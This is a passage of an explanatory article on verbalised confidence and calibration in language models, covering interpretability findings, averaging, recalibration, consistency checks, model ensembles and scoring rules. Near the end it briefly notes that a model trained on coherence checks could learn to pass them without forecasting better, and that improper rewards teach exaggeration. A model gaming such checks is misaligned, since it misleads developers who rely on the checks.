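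The human values helped predict which answers were right in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, where the values did worse than chance. One cause of the poor results is that models often use words like "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person would be.

Duan and colleagues therefore estimated new values for each model from how often its answers were right. If a model's answers whose only uncertainty word was "possible" were right 80% of the time, "possible" would get a value of about 80%. These values predicted correctness better than the human ones. But they measure accuracy rather than spread, and a model could use "possible" for an answer it gives every time.

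A model's stated confidence can also depend on how it is asked to answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles in which the right level of certainty was known. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so the model should say only that it *might* be in the blue one. Qwen3-4B was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it answered in a sentence, in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

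The 80% may exaggerate the problem, because a 5 could mean that the model is entirely certain the puzzle doesn't settle where the pencil is. Even so, the same model, given the same evidence, can seem cautious or overconfident depending on the form of the answer.

### Inside the network

Studies of models' internal activity suggest that stated confidence starts as a stored signal, which learned habits then turn into words or numbers. The best evidence for a stored signal comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study mainly of Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model a question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request for its confidence. A language model processes text in order, so its activity at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

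The researchers intervened on this activity in several ways:

- Shifting the activity at the line break raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated. The same change one token later had no effect.
- Copying the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same.
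- At the point where the model states its confidence, blocking its access to the question and answer changed the reply about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed it about 21% of the time.

Gemma therefore seems to assess an answer as soon as it has finished it, and to retrieve that assessment if asked. The effects were partial, so other parts of the network probably contribute. The main results also held in Qwen2.5 7B and, for most of the tests, in the reasoning model Magistral.

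This is hard to reconcile with sampling, because the network assesses one answer without generating any others. It could still have learned to predict how often it would give that answer. If so, token probability should be closely related to stated confidence, but six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. However, token probability is an imperfect measure of agreement, as the different ways of writing "Barton" show. A better test would compare the stored signal with agreement over many repeated answers. Researchers could also look at questions that the model always answers the same way. If the signal still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, it could not be just an estimate of agreement.

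A model's stated confidence may reflect whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and their confidence in it. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

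When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, the rest still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar pattern. But the confidence and the choice are both judgments by the same model about the same answer, so anything that distorts one is likely to distort the other. For example, if a wrong answer looks familiar, the model may state high confidence in it and also keep it.

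*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model turns its assessment into a number. It compared the internal computations of two 3-billion-parameter models when they rated a wrong answer they had given and when they rated the right answer the researchers had substituted. It focused on cases in which the model was more confident in its own wrong answer.

Fewer than 0.6% of the connections examined, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for about three-quarters of the preference for high numbers. Mostly the same components were responsible on three sets of questions, which suggests a general tendency to give high numbers. Adjusting ten of these components reduced Qwen2.5 3B's calibration gap on one set from 49 to 11 points. The smaller gap does not mean the model's confidence became more informative, because a model that always stated its average accuracy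 would have almost no gap.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarises 2026 work by Miranda Muqing Miao and Lyle Ungar, which found that a model's stated confidence and its information about whether it is right correspond to perpendicular directions in the network's activity. One can therefore change while the other stays the same, which is a further sign that the two are separate.

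A model's verbal expressions of confidence and its numerical ratings also seem to depend on partly different processes. Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 internal features in Qwen3-4B that made the model express uncertainty. Suppressing them made it sound certain in every puzzle where it had correctly written "might". Suppressing the features most associated with certainty had no effect, so certainty appears to be the default. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 sentences that had been too certain, and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know". But it corrected only one of the 241 overconfident ratings, because the model had given the number 5 a probability of about 95% for those ratings.

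## How should one ask an AI assistant for a calibrated probability?

A stated confidence of 95% can reflect a model's habits of phrasing as much as its assessment of the answer, so people who rely on such numbers need ways to check or improve them. Sampling theories of human judgment suggest three, though these may not work for language models, which may err for other reasons. If a judgment is noisy because it rests on a few samples, asking again and averaging the answers should help. If people shrink their judgments towards the middle of the scale, moving them back towards the extremes could correct them. And if judgments contradict one another because people draw new samples for each question, the contradictions could show which judgments are unreliable.

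### Asking again and averaging

Suppose the right probability for a question is 65%, but a model's answers average 80% and typically fall about 10 points to either side of that. The typical error of an average of n independent answers is

√(bias² + scatter²/n),

where the bias is 15 points and the scatter is 10. A single answer is typically off by 18 points, an average of five by 16, and an average of a million by 15. Averaging removes the errors that differ from one answer to the next, but not the error that all the answers share.

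Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, measured how much repetition helps in practice. They tested 24 methods that use only a model's replies, without its token probabilities. The models were two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. For four of the methods, which ask the model to express its confidence, they compared one reply with five. The table shows averages over three sets of open questions:

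| How the model expressed its confidence | Calibration gap, one reply | Calibration gap, five replies | Right answer ranked above wrong one, one reply | Right answer ranked above wrong one, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number, after reasoning | 23 points | 12 points | 72% | 81% |
| Numbers for its two best answers | 21 points | 12 points | 75% | 82% |
| Probabilities for several answers and "none of the above" | 14 points | 9 points | 77% | 83% |
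| Words | 25 points | 15 points | 70% | 79% |

This improvement is larger than averaging out noise would normally give. Wang and Zhang grouped the five answers by meaning and averaged the confidence for each group, and they note that a few inconsistent answers can lower the average noticeably. If four replies name Edmund Barton with 95% confidence and the fifth names someone else, Barton's average is 76% if the fifth reply counts as zero. The average therefore combines the model's stated confidence with how often it gives the same answer. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

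Repetition made calibration worse in some cases where the model was already well calibrated. On questions about a passage and the conversation that followed it, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time. Its calibration gap grew from one point with a single reply to 11 points with five, probably because an occasional odd answer lowered a confidence that had been about right. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was right on about a quarter of the questions that required combining several facts. Averaging halved its calibration gap on those questions, from 64 points to 32, but it was still badly overconfident.

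Repeating a question does not expose every error. When Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times, all three new answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Averaging stated confidence with agreement across answers did not reliably improve on stated confidence alone, although a test with so few errors could easily miss an improvement.

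The wording of the request adds another error, which repeating the same request cannot remove. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in equivalent ways, such as asking for the probability that the answer was wrong instead of the probability that it was right. The reported confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4 to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. Rewording the question between repeats should average out some of this error, but the advantage is not large. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, a method that rewords questions did about as well as methods that repeat them unchanged.

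### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for five estimates in a single reply takes less effort than starting five conversations. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example with GPT-6.1 Sol. The model read a description of Tomasz, who hikes with a camera and keeps a list of the birds he sees, and judged how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it answered 2%. Asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, weighted 15, 30, 30, 15 and 10%, for a weighted average of 1.9%.

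The model wrote each of these five numbers after reading the ones before it, so they are not independent samples. They rise in order and lie on both sides of the answer the model gave when asked directly. If the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size would be only 1.1.

Jhang tested such prompts on four models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6, with problems that have exact answers. Some required Bayes' rule. Others gave the success rates of two groups and asked for the combined rate, and half of these described the groups by their failures instead, which should not affect the answer:

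| What the prompt asked for | Average error, Bayes' rule | Average error, combined rate | Difference between success and failure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 points | 7.9 points | 9.2 points |
| The arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.8 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Several estimates | 7.8 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 points | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |

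Asking for weights worsened all three measures, raising them by 2 to 4 points. When Jhang ignored the weights in the same replies, the results changed by less than 0.1 points, so asking for weights must have changed the estimates the models wrote.

Weighted estimates were worse than single estimates for Bayes' rule and better for the combined rate, but most of that improvement came from one model, Gemma. Working through the arithmetic was best or tied for best throughout. Asking a model to do this is useful when it can calculate the answer, but less useful for elections or product launches, where there is no formula to apply.

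Asking for several differing estimates can also make answers less accurate when the true probability is near 0% or 100%. In another of Jhang's experiments, prompts told models that an outcome had happened and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 11 points further from 100%. One likely reason is that differing estimates can't all be 100%, so their average must be lower. However, the same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer to 100%, so the effect depends on the model.

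Asking for several *answers*, each with its probability, rather than several estimates of one probability, gave the best calibration of the single-reply methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison, perhaps because it makes the model consider alternatives. Jhang found that with three possible answers, letting the model give any three probabilities and rescaling them afterwards worked better than telling it to make them add up to 100%. For example, 50, 40 and 20% become 45, 36 and 18% when each is divided by their total of 110%. This method reduced the average error from 8.7 to 7.4 points. Asking about each option in a separate conversation gave an average error of 7.0 points, which was not clearly better, and took three times as many calls.

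### Undoing the shrinkage

The Bayesian sampler's formula for a person's average judgment, m = (Np + b)/(N + 2b), can be solved for p, the probability in her mind:

p = (m(N + 2b) − b)/N.

With five samples (N = 5) and one imaginary case on each side (b = 1), a judgment of 80% becomes (0.80 × 7 − 1)/5, or 92%.

Even for people, stretching works only on averages. A single judgment based on five samples is (S + 1)/7, where S is the number of samples that contain the event. The formula turns this back into the raw fraction S/5, which removes the correction that made the judgment more accurate. It is therefore better to average many independent human judgments before stretching them.

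Stretching an overconfident model's probabilities makes them less accurate. Suppose a model states 80% on a set of questions and is right on 65% of them. Stretching 80% to 92% increases the calibration gap from 15 to 27 points and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.30. The formula also gives impossible results for numbers that models often state, such as 95%, which it turns into 113%.

The direction of a model's error can't be assumed, because a model might shrink its probabilities for the weather and exaggerate its confidence in its own answers. Even on the same questions, the error can depend on how the model is asked. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek Flash's confidence was close to its accuracy when it gave the number along with its answer. When a later prompt asked whether the answer was true, its confidence averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were right.

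### Learning the correction from past outcomes

*Recalibration* avoids this assumption by comparing a model's earlier probabilities with what happened. Suppose a model has stated 95% confidence 200 times and 150 of those answers were right. Its developer can then show users 75% whenever the model states 95%. With 200 answers, the 75% estimate is typically off by about three percentage points.

Few systems have 200 outcomes for every number they might state. A common solution, based on a method that John Platt introduced in 1999, fits a straight line to all the outcomes at once:

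log-odds of corrected probability = a + c × log-odds of stated probability.

If a is 0 and c is 0.5, a stated 80% becomes 67% and a stated 95% becomes 81%. If a is 0 and c is greater than 1, the formula moves probabilities away from 50% instead. Because a and c are fitted to outcomes, nobody has to know beforehand whether the model's stated probabilities are too close to 50%, too extreme or neither.

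Recalibration cannot add information that the stated number lacks. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions where it gave a probability of 100%. Recalibration would replace every 100% with 79%, which is more accurate, but users still could not tell which answers were wrong.

A correction may also fail on new kinds of question. With a single reply, GPT-5-mini's calibration gap in Wang and Zhang's tests was 12 points on questions that required combining several facts and one point on conversational questions. A correction that fixed the first set would probably worsen calibration on the second. This can also happen within a single agent task. Lin and colleagues warn that pooling all the steps of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late, so early and late steps may need separate corrections.

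Recalibration also requires that the model's answers be marked correctly. Automatic marking put the accuracy of Meyer and colleagues' two models at 86% and 88%. After the researchers checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, the figures were 91% and 92%. A developer who recalibrated on the automatic marks would have lowered the models' confidence to fit mistakes in the answer key.

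### Checking related questions

Some outcomes are years away, so there are no results yet to recalibrate on, but contradictions between a model's answers can be found immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten checks that use groups of related questions. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass, a 90% chance that it will become law this year if it passes, and a 40% chance of both. The first two answers imply 54% for the third, so at least one of the three is wrong.

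The researchers measured the size of a contradiction in two ways. The first is the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite narrowly fails this test. Giving them 89% and 1% is more than five times as bad, although the total is again 10 points away from 100%, because errors near the ends of the scale allow larger profits. The second is how unlikely the model's answers would be if they came from a forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts how often each event occurs, much as sampling theories say people do.

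They tested eight models, all now old, on questions from prediction markets and news articles. Models that did better on the conditional check, as in the bill example, also forecast more accurately. On the profit measure, the correlation between a model's incoherence and its Brier score was 0.92 for the market questions and 0.71 for the news questions. Asking about an event and its opposite was less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link arises because more capable models do better at both coherence and forecasting, but over all ten checks incoherence predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than a general test of college-level knowledge did.

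Removing contradictions from a model's forecasts does not necessarily improve them. A model that answered 50% to every question would be consistent about an event and its opposite, but its answers would give no information about which events are more likely. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. If the model gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, which implies 40% for the event, the program changed the forecast for the event to about 45%. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more coherent on other checks.

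Asking also for the probability that an event won't happen is an easy way to catch one error, overestimating whatever the question asks about. If a model overestimates by 10 points, it gives 70% to an event with a 60% chance and 50% to its opposite. Averaging 70% with 100% − 50% gives the correct 60%. This doesn't correct shrinkage toward 50%, and it works only if the first answer is not in the model's context when it answers the second question.

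### Combining forecasts from different models

Two models are less likely than one model asked twice to make the same mistake. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the benefit with an exact identity for the squared error that underlies the Brier score:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

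Suppose two models give 60% and 80% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.01 is the square of each forecast's 10-point distance from the average. If both models had given 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error. The squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual squared errors, but it can be higher than that of the best forecast, as it is here.

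Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 forecasting tournament questions about whether events would happen between May and July 2025. One was whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. Five models received the same research material, and each made three forecasts per question. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points. The best combination of five forecasts used two from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 worsened the result the most, by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model by itself. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1 points.

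The researchers picked the best of 101 combinations by its score on one set of questions, so it would probably score worse on new ones. But other work also suggests that variety matters more than the number of models. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) grouped 25 models by their behaviour and took one from each of three groups. Together, these three predicted better than a vote of all 25, with 88% fewer model calls. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adding a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve a combined forecast more than adding a stronger one that makes the same errors.

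One can also use past outcomes to decide how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 questions from a prediction market, without letting them search the internet. He fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each model's probability by a learned weight, to 160 earlier questions and tested it on 94 later ones. The regression had a lower Brier score than any single model, the unweighted average or the median. A small neural network did about equally well, so the benefit seems to come from simple weighting.

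Another method Douven tested averages log-odds instead of probabilities. Forecasts of 90% and 99% correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. Averaging their log-odds gives about 30 to 1, or 97%, while the ordinary average is 94.5%. Like inverting the Bayesian sampler, averaging log-odds pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, and it is equally risky if the models are already overconfident.

Douven also shows that such tests can easily mislead, because a model's training data may include the outcome of any event that happened before the data ends. Over all the questions, the large commercial models seemed to be 36% better than small ones that run on a personal computer. The difference was only 9% on questions whose answers came after every model's training data ended. On these later questions, the models were still much less accurate than the market had been when their training data ended.

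### Rewarding honest probabilities

A developer can also train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. The choice of reward is important. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states q. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can change only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. An honest probability therefore gives the best expected score, and a rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. A reward based on the absolute difference between q and the outcome is not proper. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so training would teach the model to exaggerate. Rewarding only correct answers gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately.

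The Brier score needs a supplement when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. An absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn a perfect score. One solution is to give a point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. The expected reward is then

p² − (q − p)²,

which is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model is honest about it, and the absurd answer earns nothing.

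Several projects have used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to improve models' probabilities. Meyer and colleagues describe LoVeC, a 2025 method that trains a model in this way to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. Aitchison and colleagues' 2026 study included a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to forecast by reinforcement learning, on questions that were not in the test. It performed about as well as the leading models. In the best mixture the researchers found of this model, GPT-5 and Gemini, it received 56% of the weight, and adding it improved the score by about 2.7 points.

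This is good evidence that training on outcomes can make an open model a useful forecaster. It is weaker evidence for proper scoring rules, because Aitchison and colleagues do not specify the reward or compare it with another. Some of the new model's value in the mixture also came from making different errors than the other models did, which could happen without better calibration.

Training a model on the coherence of its forecasts instead of on outcomes would avoid the wait for events to happen, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the model could learn to pass the coherence checks without forecasting any better.

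### A procedure for users

Someone who wants a probability from an assistant could proceed as follows, stopping once the answer is good enough for the decision:

1. Write down your own estimate first, which costs a minute. Your errors probably differ from the model's, so an average of the two may beat either. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident.
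2. Ask a precise question with a deadline, and request a percentage for each possible answer, including "none of these". This takes one reply. Keep to a scale from 0 to 100, because Jhang found that scales from 0 to 13 or 15 added 7 to 12 points of error on problems with exact answers.
3. If the answer follows from known numbers, ask for the calculation. The reply will be longer, but in Jhang's tests this almost eliminated the error.
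4. Ask for the probability of the opposite in a new conversation. If the two answers are far from adding up to 100%, don't rely on either. A small discrepancy is not proof of accuracy.
5. For an important question, ask again in new conversations, preferably with models from different companies. Five replies cost five times as much as one. They are most useful when the answers differ, since unanimous answers may share a mistake.
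6. Keep a list of the model's confident answers and whether they turned out to be right. If 14 of 20 answers at 95% were right, treat the next 95% as roughly 70%. With so few answers, that figure is typically off by about ten points, but it is still a better guide than the original number.

### A procedure for developers

Developers can test these methods on their own product instead of relying on averages from other people's:

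1. Collect a few hundred questions like those that users ask, with known outcomes. For forecasts, use events that came after the model's training data ended. Have people check the apparent errors. This is likely to be the most expensive step, but every later one depends on it.
2. Measure calibration with one reply and with five. Five replies usually helped in Wang and Zhang's study, but they made some good results worse, so it is worth finding out before paying five times as much for every answer.
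3. Try replacing some of the repeats with replies from models that make different errors. This need not cost more, and three well-chosen models may be enough.
4. Fit a recalibration line on half of the questions and test it on the other half. The computation costs almost nothing. Repeat it whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes, because any of these can change the error.
5. For events that are years away, check groups of related questions in separate conversations. This takes two to four calls per group. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks about events up to 2028. Use contradictions to decide which forecasts need a closer look, rather than assuming that removing them makes the forecasts accurate.
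6. If the model's weights are available and there are enough outcomes, train it with a proper scoring rule. This requires far more computing than recalibration, but it can teach the model to tell its good answers from its bad ones, which recalibration cannot do. Keep some outcomes out of the training to check that it has worked.
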